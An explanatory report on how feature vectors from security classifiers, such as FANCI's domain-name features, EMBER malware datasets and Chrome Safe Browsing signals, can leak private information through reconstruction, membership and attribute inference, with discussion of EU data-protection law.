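# Privacy risks of sharing feature representations instead of raw records in security classifiers

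## Records, features and the three kinds of leakage

A security classifier is a program that sorts computer activity into harmless and malicious. Its input may be an email, a program file, a network connection or a domain name. Developers build it by giving a machine-learning algorithm many labelled examples, from which it learns patterns that separate the two classes. Examples from several networks often help, because harmless traffic at a hospital looks different from harmless traffic at an engineering firm. Organisations therefore have a reason to pool their data or send it to a provider that classifies it for them. But each record (one raw item of security data) documents something that a person or a machine did, which gives organisations a reason not to share it.

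A common compromise is to keep the records private and share features, numbers that a program computes from each record, such as its length or the proportion of its characters that are digits. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the recipient already knows and wants to find out, even if the numbers look anonymous.

### What failed lookups disclose

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a server. A name that does not resolve is called a non-existent domain (NXD). Malware produces many NXDs because many infected machines find their controller through a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which computes a list of domain names. *FANCI* (Schüppen, Teubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that a DGA generates between 1 and 10,000 names a day, depending on the malware. The controller's operator runs the same algorithm, registers a few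 of the names in advance and waits for the infected machines to try them. A defender would have to block every name on the list, because the operator needs only one to work. Most of the attempts fail, however, and a classifier that recognises these failures can expose an infected machine before it receives any instructions.

Some of these names are easy to spot, such as the random strings that the Kraken malware generates (bknllsnbfzqr.net, for example). Matsnu instead joins English words, as in salt-amount-pattern.com, and names like this are still hard to detect. *Gravity Falls* (2026) compared detectors on domains from text-message phishing and found that both traditional and machine-learning methods did best on random strings and much worse on dictionary words.

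To learn the difference, a classifier also needs harmless NXDs, and failed lookups are plentiful. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dial "N" for NXDomain*, counted 146 billion non-existent names in a DNS database covering 2014 to 2022. The central DNS server at RWTH Aachen University in Germany recorded about 700 million failed responses for 35.8 million distinct names in 31 days of 2017. That server handles queries from institutes, student residences and the university hospital.

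Schüppen and colleagues print a few of the Aachen names. Some are mistyped addresses, such as univresity.edu and mcirosfot.com. Chrome looked up random strings such as wfnfhde to check for hijacked DNS answers, and some antivirus programs send signature checks as DNS queries, which can also leave traces. Misconfigured devices account for other failures. One name, under a subdomain called matha, begins with brn and twelve hexadecimal digits, the default pattern for a Brother network printer and its hardware address. Another contains swyx, the name of a maker of office telephone software.

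Drichel, Holmes and colleagues (2021), in *The More, the Better?*, rate NXDs as less sensitive than names that resolve, because nobody can piece together a full browsing history from failed lookups alone. They still rule out sharing harmless NXDs directly. A typing error hints at the site an employee meant to visit, and a lookup by outdated software can reveal a weakness to an attacker. The malicious half of the training data does not have this problem, because anyone building a detector can get it from DGArchive, a repository of names from known DGAs. Public lists of popular websites are a poor substitute for the harmless half, as Drichel and colleagues found that training on public data was not enough to classify private NXDs. The best forms of joint training cut false alarms by up to 51.7% in their experiments, which is a real incentive to cooperate.

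Malware files can also be sensitive, even though the attacker wrote them. Chuang, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Utopia of Dataset Sharing*, give the example of ShadowHammer, a 2018 campaign in which attackers planted a backdoor in the update tool of the computer maker ASUS. Kaspersky, the security company that discovered the campaign, found the code on the machines of over 57,000 of its users, but it stayed inactive on nearly all of them. It activated only if a network adapter's MAC address, a hardware identifier, matched one on a list inside the file, so anyone who shared the file also shared the list of intended victims.

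The attackers stored the MAC addresses as MD5 hashes, fixed-length fingerprints that nobody can practically compute backwards. Kaspersky extracted more than 600 hashed addresses from over 200 samples and still recovered all of them. Hashing protects short, structured values poorly because anyone can hash every candidate and compare the results. A MAC address has 48 bits, and the first 24 usually identify the manufacturer, so each manufacturer prefix leaves only about 16.8 million candidates. One recovered address belonged to a VMware virtual adapter, so Kaspersky concluded that one of the targets used VMware's software, as many software engineers do.

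### From a record to a list of numbers

A feature extractor turns each record into a feature vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Holmes, Drichel and Meyer (2021), in *Sharing FANCI Features*, write the extractor as a function E: S → F, so the feature vector of a record s is E(s). For domain names, S is the set of strings of up to 253 characters over an alphabet of 39 (letters, digits, dot, hyphen and underscore), and F is the set of possible feature vectors.

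FANCI, a detector by Schüppen and colleagues, uses hand-crafted features, each defined by a person. It processes one domain name at a time and needs no information about who requested it or when. The 2018 article lists 21 features, some of which consist of several values. Holmes and colleagues list each value separately, for a total of 45. Fifteen are structural and describe how the name is put together, such as its total length, the number of subdomains, and whether it ends in a valid top-level domain such as .com. Eight are linguistic, including the share of vowels and the share of characters in runs of consonants. The remaining 22 are statistical.

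Most of the statistical features summarise n-grams, the substrings of n characters in a name. For n = 1, 2 and 3, FANCI counts how often each distinct substring occurs and keeps seven statistics of those counts: the mean, standard deviation, median, minimum, maximum and the two quartiles. The last feature is the Shannon entropy, −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the relative frequency of character c. It rises as a name uses more distinct characters more evenly. The table shows some of the features for a harmless name and a DGA name from the 2018 article.

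| Feature | bnxd.rwth-aachen.de | dekh1her76avy0qnelivijwd1.ddns.net |
|---|---|---|
| Length (structural) | 19 | 34 |
| Mean subdomain length (structural) | 7.5 | 25 |
| Share of digits (linguistic) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Distinct characters (linguistic) | 12 | 18 |
| Share in consonant runs (linguistic) | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Highest count of one character (statistical) | 2 | 3 |
| Entropy in bits (statistical) | 3.51 | 4.05 |

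Many features ignore the dots and the public suffix, the ending under which people can register names, such as .de or .ddns.net. Using a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, FANCI classified 99.76% of names correctly in a test that mixed 59 DGAs. It does this without recording which letters a name contains, so replacing the b in bnxd.rwth-aachen.de with a k changes none of the 45 numbers.

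An embedding is a feature vector that a trained neural network computes. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) describes the usual construction for sentences. The network converts each word into a vector, processes the sequence to compute a vector hᵢ that reflects the context of each position i, and often averages these context vectors to get Φ(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ hᵢ for a sentence x of ℓ words. A network can process domain names in a similar way, character by character. Endgame, one of the detectors that Drichel and colleagues tested, assigns each character a learned vector and passes the sequence through a recurrent layer of 128 units, whose output is an embedding of the name. Newer detectors such as *DRIFT* (2026) use transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

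For privacy, the important difference is whether people or training determined what to keep. Anyone can read FANCI's formulas and see what they discard. Training determines the contents of an embedding, and a network may preserve details of the input that are unrelated to its task. Song and Raghunathan warn against assuming that an embedding is safe because it is "simply a vector of real numbers". The choice between features and embeddings also affects detection, since Drichel and colleagues report that deep-learning detectors have outperformed feature-based ones in earlier comparisons.

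### Why less information can still be too much

Sharing feature vectors never discloses more about the records than sharing the records themselves, because computing features cannot add information about a record. This limit is called the data processing inequality. Let X be any secret connected with a record s, and let I(X; Y) be the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Then I(X; E(s)) ≤ I(X; s) for any extractor E, and further processing by the recipient cannot increase the information about X.

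However, the inequality sets only an upper limit, which can be far above what a data owner would accept. A string of 15 characters from FANCI's alphabet can carry up to 79 bits. Whether a hospital runs a vulnerable program is a single bit, and an extractor could discard the other 78 and keep that one. Background knowledge lets a recipient do more with the few bits that remain. For example, a recipient with a list of a million plausible names needs only about 20 bits to single out one of them. How much an extractor compresses the data is therefore a poor measure of safety unless one also specifies the secret and the recipient.

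Holmes and colleagues assume a semi-honest recipient, who follows the agreed protocol but studies everything it receives. This recipient knows the feature extractor, which is public, has unlimited computing power, and may own any number of harmless NXDs, provided that none comes from the target. The recipient could be a partner university or a company that sells detection as a service. Neither would have to break into anything, and the data owner would notice nothing, because the attack runs entirely on the recipient's own machines. The model excludes recipients who cheat, for instance by feeding manipulated data into joint training. A sharing scheme should therefore at least resist a semi-honest recipient.

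### Reconstruction, membership inference and attribute inference

Reconstruction means recovering a record, or something close to it, from its feature vector. Given f = E(s), the attacker looks for a name s′ that resembles s and satisfies E(s′) = f. Resemblance is the harder condition to meet because any record that the extractor maps to f is a pre-image of f, and the name with k in place of b is as good a pre-image as the original. In the Aachen data, a successful reconstruction would return mcirosfot.com and so reveal the site that somebody meant to visit. Holmes and colleagues concluded that FANCI's vectors resist this attack fairly well.

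In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the shared set or in the data that trained a model. Suppose that an outdated program keeps looking up one dead domain. An attacker who confirms that domain in a hospital's data learns that the hospital runs the program, without recovering any domain names they didn't already know. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) defines the threat for trained models as a game. A referee flips a fair coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same source, and the attacker guesses which it is. The attacker's advantage is 2·Pr[correct] − 1, so pure guessing scores 0 and an attack that is right 60% of the time scores 0.2. Because this advantage is an average, an attack with no overall advantage may still be reliable against a few unusual records.

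Attribute inference is the prediction of a sensitive fact about a record or its source. For example, Chrome looks up random names such as wfnfhde. Nobody could recover those letters from FANCI's numbers, but the vector records a short name with one part, no digits and no valid top-level domain. Several such vectors in a set suggest that somebody on the network uses Chrome. As *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out, a fact can be inferred even if it isn't among the features, as long as they correlate with it. To train a predictor, though, an attacker needs vectors for which the answer is already known. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's output, recommends comparing attribute accuracy with the frequency of each answer, because if 70% of networks use a program, guessing "yes" every time is right 70% of the time.

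Terminology in this field is unsettled. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) found in *Inference Attacks* that some papers use "model inversion" for attribute inference and others use it for reconstruction. Their paper reserves "property inference" for facts about a whole dataset, such as the test environment in which a company recorded its malware. When an organisation shares its own traffic, such facts often describe the organisation itself.

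A failed attack of one kind is no evidence that the other two would fail, because each needs different information. An attacker cannot reverse the ShadowHammer hashes by calculation, but can quickly find their inputs by hashing guesses and comparing the results. An attacker can also identify the origin of the Chrome lookups without being able to recover their letters. Attribute inference may fail if the attacker lacks labelled examples, but checking for a known name does not require them.

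Success at one kind of attack sometimes carries over to another. In *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, Levi and Dagan (2026) observe that a reconstruction attack also establishes membership for every record it outputs, but that membership inference does not generally allow reconstruction. They prove that it does when the attacker designs the data distribution and can list the candidate records, because the attacker can then test each candidate and keep those that pass. The test needs a very low false-alarm rate. For 1,000 training records and a tolerated failure probability of around 0.1, their construction uses ten million candidates and a false-alarm rate on the order of one in a hundred million.

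Unlike a failed experiment, a mathematical guarantee against one kind of leakage can also limit another. Salem and colleagues present a theorem by which any attribute-inference attack on a model's training data yields a membership attack with the same advantage, so a proven limit on membership inference also limits attribute inference. In the other direction, the limit is weaker by a factor of m, the number of values the attribute can take. With 20 possible values, a proven limit of 0.05 on attribute inference allows a membership advantage of up to 1, the maximum. Resistance to membership inference does not guarantee resistance to reconstruction in their framework, because their reconstruction attacker knows every training record except one. These theorems concern what a trained model reveals about its training data. They do not apply to sharing feature vectors, which give the recipient a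 numerical description of each record.

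## Establish who receives the features and what travels with them

How much a recipient can learn from a feature representation depends on who they are and what else they receive with it. Holmes and colleagues consider training partners and detection services, but the public can also receive features, because malware researchers publish feature datasets for anyone to download.

### Three ways to share features

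| | Pooling for joint training | Publishing a dataset | Using a classification service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves | A batch of vectors | A fixed set of vectors | One vector per item, as it occurs |
| Who sees it | The partners, or whoever trains the model | Anyone | The provider |
| For how long | Through training, and usually later retraining | Permanently | Seconds, or longer if the provider keeps logs |
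| Is the extractor known? | Yes | Almost always | Yes |
| What else arrives | Labels, the contributor's identity | Labels, dates, file hashes | Time, network address, account |

A data owner should assume in each case that the recipient knows the extractor. Partners have to compute their features identically, using the same list of public suffixes that comes with FANCI's code, or their vectors would not be comparable. A service provider normally writes the extractor and gives it to clients. Publishers could keep theirs secret, but then nobody else could apply a classifier trained on the dataset to a new file. Scaling the numbers does not hide the original values. FANCI divides the length of a domain name by 253, so a recipient can recover the length by multiplying by 253.

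In pooled DGA training, partners learn little from the label, since the malicious names come from a public repository and everyone knows that a hospital contributes only harmless ones. The hospital's identity matters more, because it links anything a partner infers from the batch to that hospital. Repeated lookups can also reveal information. The Aachen server recorded about 20 failed responses for each distinct name. If an organisation shares one vector per lookup, an outdated program that retries the same dead domain every hour will stand out. Sharing one vector per distinct name, in random order, removes the counts and the sequence.

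A classification service needs each vector promptly, so the provider learns roughly when the lookup happened even if the client sends no timestamp. The provider also sees the client's network address and usually requires an account for billing. However, it does not need to know which machine made the lookup. The client can attach a random number to each request, record which machine each number belongs to, and use that record to match the returned verdict to the machine.

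Split learning resembles such a service, except that the client sends the output of a neural network's first layers. In federated learning, partners exchange model updates instead of readable feature vectors. Classifying encrypted data also avoids handing over readable vectors.

Before testing any attack, the data owner should be able to answer these questions:

1. Who can obtain the vectors, including anyone to whom the recipient may pass them?
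2. How long will they keep them, and could the owner verify deletion?
3. Does each vector describe a single record, and do repeats and their order survive?
4. Can the recipient run the extractor on records of their own choice?
5. Does anything in the shipment contain raw text or identify the record directly, such as a URL or a file hash?
6. What connects a vector with a person, a machine or an organisation?
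7. Which plausible records and labelled examples does the recipient already have?

If a unique identifier travels with the vector, the recipient may not need an attack at all.

### What published malware datasets contain

The best-known public feature datasets in security describe program files. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) released features of 1.1 million Windows programs, of which 400,000 were malicious, 400,000 harmless and 300,000 unlabelled. They left out the programs themselves, mainly for legal reasons. Copyright often prevents people from redistributing harmless software, and VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products, does not let customers pass its files on. Anderson and Roth also worried about giving live malware to people who might not take precautions. Endgame, the security company behind the dataset, likewise attributed the omission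 to other people's intellectual property in its announcement, *Introducing Ember*.

Each feature vector comes with the SHA-256 hash of the program it describes. In practice no other file shares that hash, so it identifies the program. Anderson and Roth included the hashes so that researchers could find the original files, and checked that VirusTotal had every labelled one. Anyone with suitable access to VirusTotal can look up the hash and download the program, without reconstructing it from the features.

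Many of the features are also close to raw content. EMBER distributes readable "raw features", along with code that turns them into the numbers a classifier uses. The raw features include the names of the functions a program imports or exports, the names of its sections, and the build time in its header. Anderson and Roth print the entry for a 33,334-byte program that imports the function GetTickCount. The entry gives only the month the program appeared, January 2017, but its build time is precise to the second and falls on 8 April 2013. Text inside a program is better protected because EMBER keeps only statistics about it, such as the number of strings and how many look like file paths or web addresses.

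Converting the raw features to numbers removes the names. The code hashes each imported function to one of 1,024 positions in the vector and each exported function to one of 128. Several names can share a position, so a recipient can't recover a name from the vector with certainty. But the hash function is public, so a recipient who suspects that a program uses a particular function can compute its position and check whether the value there is nonzero.

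*SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) includes more of the original material. It contains EMBER features for nearly 20 million Windows files from 2017 to 2019, plus all the metadata that a public parsing tool could extract from them. It also includes 9.9 million full malware files, with two header fields set to zero so that the programs would not run. Harang and Rudd withheld the roughly 9.5 million harmless files because of possible intellectual property claims, but released those files' hashes and metadata.

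*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) covers 3.2 million newer files in six formats, including Android apps and PDF documents. Joyce and colleagues could not release the files, but they supply code that VirusTotal customers can use to download them. Each entry records, to the second, when the file was first uploaded to VirusTotal, and includes a TLSH digest, a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the file changes slightly. Joyce and colleagues used TLSH to discard near-duplicates, with a threshold that earlier work had found to match unrelated files in only about 0.002% of cases. Someone with one version of a document could use the digests to look for other versions.

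The new features record when somebody last signed a program and count matches for 76 strings and patterns, such as Bitcoin wallets. For PDFs, EMBER2024 extracts only general properties, such as file size and statistics of bytes and strings, which fill the first 696 of the vector's 2,568 positions. These numbers contain none of the document's sentences, but anyone who has a copy of one of the roughly 32,000 harmless PDFs can confirm that it is in the dataset by computing its hash. A supplement also contains the raw bytes and disassembled code of 16.3 million functions from malicious files, according to CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024* (2025).

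The files behind these datasets were already on VirusTotal, and the researchers wanted others to find them, so the datasets' long public use does not show that publishing features protects private records. An organisation that published features of its in-house software in the same format would disclose the function names its developers chose, even if it removed the hashes. It also could not take the data back once others had copied it, and a public dataset can spread widely. By 2025, Joyce and colleagues had counted over 600 citations of the original EMBER from more than 350 institutions.

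### Chrome's phishing detection

Google's Chrome browser sends features to Safe Browsing, a classification service that warns users of dangerous websites. Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* describes two levels of protection. With standard protection, Chrome first checks a page's URL against a list of safe sites stored on the device. If the URL is not on the list, Chrome sends an obfuscated portion of it to Google through a server that another company operates. The server hides the user's IP address from Google, and neither company can connect the real URL with the user's IP address.

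A list cannot include a phishing page that appeared a few minutes ago, so Chrome also checks page content on the device for signs of phishing. Google's help page gives phishing and social-engineering terms as examples, and says Chrome sends "a small set of visual features" for comparison with known dangerous sites. If a page fails the check, Chrome sends a report that may include the full URL and bits of page content. The same can happen when somebody enters a saved password on an uncommon site. Chrome sends these reports directly to Google instead of through the intermediate server, so Google also sees the user's IP address.

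Suppose a report contains E(s), the features of page s, and the page's full URL u. The recipient can read u to see which page the user visited, so even an extractor that returned zero for every page would not hide the visit. If the page is public, the recipient can open it and see roughly what the user saw. The URL may also contain a search term or the name of a document.

Features can still protect content that the URL does not give access to, such as the balance on a bank page after login. This works only if the corresponding page text is not sent with them, but according to Google's description, a report may include some of that text.

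Enhanced protection, which is opt-in, sends more. When Chrome has no information about a site, it sends Google the URL and a sample of the page's content. Google also receives information about downloads, browser extensions and the system. If users are signed in, it links the data across their Google Account, so that a phishing attempt in Gmail can lead to stricter checks in Chrome. Google then knows the page, the approximate time and the account holder. Google says it uses Safe Browsing data only for security, but the help page gives no retention period.

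Since May 2025, Chrome has used a language model as another feature extractor. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) explain in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* that the model, Gemini Nano, runs on the user's device when a page does something typical of fake technical-support sites, such as trying to take control of the keyboard. The model extracts security signals from the page's contents, including the page's intent. Chrome sends these signals to Safe Browsing, which combines them with other information about the site and makes the final decision.

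Local processing is useful because the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes and may show Google's crawlers something different from what it shows a user. It also lets the model read the whole page without Chrome sending all of it to Google. However, a description of the page's intent is meant to preserve meaning, so it may disclose more about the content than visual features or character counts would. Chrome sends the model's signals only for users with enhanced protection, whose URLs Google may receive anyway.

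In 2026 the blog That Privacy Guy reported that Google had removed a privacy statement from Chrome's settings. Its screenshots show that the older text said on-device models for features like scam detection ran "without sending your data to Google servers", and that the newer text omits those words. The blogger suggests that the statement was false, that Chrome's behaviour was about to change, or that Google's lawyers did not want to defend the wording, but has no evidence showing which explanation is right.

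Bawa and colleagues had already written in 2025 that the model's signals go to Google for users with enhanced protection, so the missing words do not show that Chrome began to send more data. For those users, the old statement was misleading unless signals extracted from a page do not count as their data. A data owner assessing a similar service should ask where the local model's output goes, since "runs on your device" describes only where the computation happens.

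### When EU law treats features as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about an identified or identifiable person. The same feature vector can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on whether each organisation can identify the person.

The leading case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so that linking a comment to its author required additional information. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled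 the EDPS's decision in 2023. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's ruling in EDPS v SRB, reversed the lower court's ruling on 4 September 2025 and sent the case back.

The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every recipient. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that the data fall outside that definition for Deloitte only if Deloitte cannot undo the pseudonymisation. The test considers all means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. For feature vectors, these would include matching and inference attacks that a recipient could realistically carry out. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but its relevant provisions correspond to the GDPR's.

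The sender still has its own duties. The Court assessed the SRB's obligation to inform people from the SRB's position when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone from them. A company that collects personal data and later shares features therefore cannot leave the recipient out of its privacy notice just because the recipient cannot identify anyone. Passing the data on can also change whether it counts as personal data. PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers* quotes a passage under which people count as identifiable if a later recipient may have reasonable means of identifying them.

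The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has since drafted guidance on applying the ruling. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a provider that processes data on a client's behalf must judge whether the data are personal from the client's perspective. If a retailer can identify its customers in the records it sends to an agency for analysis, the records are personal data for the agency as well. A hospital that outsources DGA detection would be in a similar position, so converting its lookups to features would not by itself free the provider from the GDPR. Google decides for itself how to use Safe Browsing data, so its own perspective would presumably apply, although a URL linked to a named account is hard to call anonymous from any perspective.

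An independent partner can be in a better position. The EDPB gives the example of a research institute that receives excerpts from patient records and decides for itself how to study them. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on what it can find out. Partners who plan a detector together may be less independent, because a party that helps determine the purpose and means of processing can share legal responsibility even without access to the data.

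If the features will be published, the assessment has to include capable readers. The EDPB cites a case about a press release in which the Court considered what investigative journalists could discover. Researchers with the same extractor and many candidate records would be comparable readers of a feature dataset.

Under the draft guidelines, data are anonymous if no relevant recipient can isolate an individual's data, link them with other data or infer information about the individual. Failing one of these three technical criteria calls for further analysis, but does not automatically make the data personal. The EDPB warns that identification is more likely to succeed against detailed, individual-level data with many dimensions, which describes many feature sets.

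These rules could still change. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed a narrower definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Stalla-Bourdillon (2026), in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected this approach in February 2026 after a negative opinion from the EDPB and the EDPS. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council confirmed in October that it wanted to keep the GDPR's definition, and that the European Parliament had not yet agreed on a position.

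It may be unclear whether a record containing a domain name relates to a person. The EDPB looks for a connection through the information's content, purpose or effect. A mistyped address records something a person did, whereas a printer's automatic lookup mainly describes a device, unless someone uses it to learn about the printer's owner. The GDPR protects people, not organisations as such, so a feature set may be legally anonymous and still reveal to an attacker that a hospital runs vulnerable software.

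## Test whether hand-crafted features can be turned back into records

When no URL, file hash or account is shared with the features, a recipient who wants the records has to reconstruct them from the feature values. FANCI's vectors omit the letters of a domain name, so a recipient can derive some properties of the name but must guess the rest. For some names, too many guesses fit equally well to identify the right one, while for others only a few are plausible.

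### How many names fit one vector

Holmes and colleagues first compare the number of possible names with the number of possible feature vectors. There are about 3.55 × 10^402 strings of 4 to 253 characters over FANCI's 39-character alphabet. They estimate the number of vectors by multiplying the number of values each feature can take, counting a yes-or-no feature as 2, the length as 250, and a feature that depends on others as 1. The product is about 2.71 × 10^65, so on average about 10^337 names share each vector.

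This average has little to do with real names. Each extra character multiplies the number of strings by 39, so more than 97% of the strings in the count are exactly 253 characters long. There are fewer strings of up to 41 characters than estimated vectors, so based on the totals alone, each name of that length could have its own vector.

Short names share vectors only because the features ignore some details of the names. Holmes and colleagues therefore also count how many names produce a given vector. Before counting, they combine features to derive facts that the vector does not contain directly. The table applies their rules to an invented name, mail7.lab.example.de.

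| Derived fact | Rule | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| p₁, characters without dots and suffix | distinct characters ÷ character diversity | 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 |
| p₂, number of parts before the suffix | p₁ ÷ mean subdomain length | 15 ÷ 5 = 3 |
| p₃, length of the suffix | total length − (p₁ + p₂) | 20 − 18 = 2 |
| p₄, digits | share of digits × p₁ | 1/15 × 15 = 1 |
| p₅, vowels | share of vowels × (p₁ − p₄) | 6/14 × 14 = 6 |
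| p₆, other characters | p₁ − (p₄ + p₅) | 15 − 7 = 8 |

This name has 15 characters, nine of them distinct, and only one pattern of repetition gives its entropy: two characters occur three times, two occur twice and five occur once. The characters themselves remain unknown.

Holmes and colleagues then multiply the remaining choices. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, the number of possible layouts is

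C(p₁, p₄) · C(p₁ − p₄, p₅) · C(p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1).

The first two terms place the digits and the vowels, and the third places the dots. The example has 15 · 3,003 · 91 layouts, or about 4.1 million. The number of ways to fill a layout with characters is

Σ C(10, d) · C(5, v) · C(24, o) · d^p₄ · v^p₅ · o^p₆,

where d, v and o are the numbers of distinct digits, vowels and other characters, and the sum covers every combination that is consistent with the vector. In the example, the true combination is one digit, three vowels and five others. It alone contributes 10 · 10 · 42,504 · 1 · 3^6 · 5^8, or about 1.2 × 10^15. Multiplied by the layouts, that makes roughly 5 × 10^21 strings. The full formula also multiplies by the number of public suffixes of the right length, since .de could equally be .fr.

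The formula overcounts somewhat because it allows a dot among the 24 other characters, although this part of the name has none, and because a term such as 3^6 includes strings that use fewer than three vowels. Correcting both and applying the repetition pattern leaves about 3 × 10^20 strings for the true combination, which is too many for anyone to pick the right one at random.

### Most of those strings are not plausible names

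An attacker would not pick at random, however. FANCI always computes the same vector for the same name, so the probability that a vector f came from the name s is

P(s | f) = P(s) / Σ P(s′),

where the sum covers every name s′ that has the vector f, and P(s) is the probability of the name before anyone has seen the vector. Trillions of pre-images that nobody ever looks up add almost nothing to the sum. The attack succeeds if one or a few plausible names account for most of it.

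The name kail7.lab.exakple.de has the same vector as mail7.lab.example.de, but few people would guess it. The ten names from mail0.lab.example.de to mail9.lab.example.de also share that vector, because FANCI does not distinguish between digits. Other rearrangements have different vectors. With the dots removed, lab.mail7.example.de has b next to m, which raises the share of characters in consonant runs from 0.20 to 0.33, and lab7.mail.example.de contains the pair "le" twice, whereas no pair occurs more than once in the original. A recipient who knows which organisation sent the vector, and guesses that it has a numbered mail server in a lab, could confirm that the guess fits but could not determine the number.

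Mistyped domain names can be even easier to narrow down. FANCI computes the same 45 numbers for mcirosfot.com, a name from the Aachen data, as for microsoft.com. The two have the same letters, and their consonant runs and substring counts happen to agree. Other nine-letter names may share the vector too, so a match alone would not prove which name produced it. But an attacker who applied common typing errors to a list of popular websites would soon find this name, and several of the matching misspellings would be of the same site.

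Chrome's random lookups are at the opposite extreme. Hundreds of millions of strings share the feature vector of wfnfhde, for example, and all are about equally likely, so background knowledge would not help an attacker choose among them.

### Training a network to reverse FANCI

Holmes and colleagues recognised that real names are spread unevenly over the possible strings. They therefore trained a neural network on real NXDs to see whether it could learn the reverse mapping. Their data came from three sources:

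- RWTH Aachen University supplied about 26 million distinct names from September 2019.
- Masaryk University in the Czech Republic supplied 8 million from mid-May to mid-June 2020.
- CESNET, an association of 27 Czech universities that runs a national research network, supplied about 362,000 from part of a single day in June 2020.

They removed names that appeared in more than one source or in DGArchive, and downsampled the two larger sets to the size of the third. This simulates an attacker who has harmless names from one network and receives feature vectors from another.

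The network is a decoder that generates a name one character at a time. Two parallel pairs of 200-unit layers transform the feature vector into the starting state of an LSTM, a recurrent network that retains information about what it has processed so far. The LSTM also has 200 units. A final layer assigns a probability to each of 42 symbols: the 39 characters and three markers for the start, the end and empty positions. The decoder has 301,642 trainable weights.

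During training, the decoder always received the correct preceding characters and predicted the next one. In the test, it continued from its own output. Holmes and colleagues compared each result with the original using the Damerau-Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring characters that turns one string into the other. They divided this distance by the length of the longer string to get a score between 0 (identical) and 1. For example, the misspelling univresity.edu is one swap away from university.edu and scores 1/14, or 0.07.

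| Decoder trained on | Tested on Aachen | Tested on Masaryk | Tested on CESNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aachen | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Masaryk | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| CESNET | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

On names from its own network, each decoder got about half of the characters wrong, with average scores from 0.46 to 0.53. On names from a foreign network, the realistic case, the averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.75. The article's text differs slightly from its table. It gives 0.45 for CESNET's own data and puts all the foreign scores above 0.65, but the table includes 0.61 and 0.65.

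The best tenth of the foreign reconstructions averaged 0.276. About 45–55% of these were reverse lookups, which are queries for the name that belongs to a numerical address. To find the name for 203.0.113.4, for example, a computer looks up 4.113.0.203.in-addr.arpa. Another 20–35% were related to spam filtering or other DNS services, such as blacklists that mail servers use to check senders. Holmes and colleagues explain that these names have a regular structure, share long endings and contain many digits, which makes their vectors different from the rest. They do not consider the names sensitive, because the names reveal neither what people browsed nor which sensitive tools the network uses.

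That judgement is too general. A correctly reconstructed reverse lookup would disclose an address that a machine on the network had looked up, and a blacklist query often contains the address of somebody who sent mail. But a score of 0.276 does not show that the decoder recovered these addresses, because a reconstruction of the 24-character example above with the right ending and eight wrong digits would score 0.33. The good results may come mostly from correct endings, especially since FANCI's features do not distinguish one digit from another.

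### Weaknesses of the experiment

Holmes and colleagues showed that one small decoder, making a single guess per feature vector, usually failed to reproduce domain names from a foreign network. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that sharing FANCI's features is low-risk.

The results on the decoders' own networks suggest that the decoders themselves caused much of the failure. Those tests included the names the decoders had trained on, yet the error was still high. The Aachen sample has 288,118 distinct vectors for about 362,000 names, so a lookup table with one stored name per vector would return about 80% of the names exactly. For the other two networks, it would return about half. The information that FANCI discards therefore cannot account for all of the error.

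How the decoder generated its output may explain part of the problem. Holmes and colleagues report a small loss in training and testing, so the decoder predicted the next character fairly well when the previous ones were correct. But when it had to predict from its own output, an early mistake could make everything after it wrong. Producing many alternatives for each vector would have reduced the effect of such mistakes.

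Holmes and colleagues also did not check whether each reconstructed name had the same feature vector as the original, although their own definition of a successful reconstruction requires it. An attacker could run the public extractor on every reconstructed name and discard those whose vectors differ from the target. Any name that fails this check is certainly wrong, so the check would solve part of a problem the paper notes, that the adversary has no clear way to tell good reconstructions from bad ones without the originals. The decoder also received no information about how FANCI works.

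Average scores also don't show how many names the decoder recovered exactly, and the article does not report that number. An attack that recovered one name in a thousand would still recover about 26,000 from a month of Aachen's distinct names. Nitz and Mandal (2024), in *Bloom Encodings in DGA Detection*, explain why a single name can matter. A misconfigured device may keep trying to reach a web service that no longer exists, and an attacker who learns its domain name can register it and impersonate the service.

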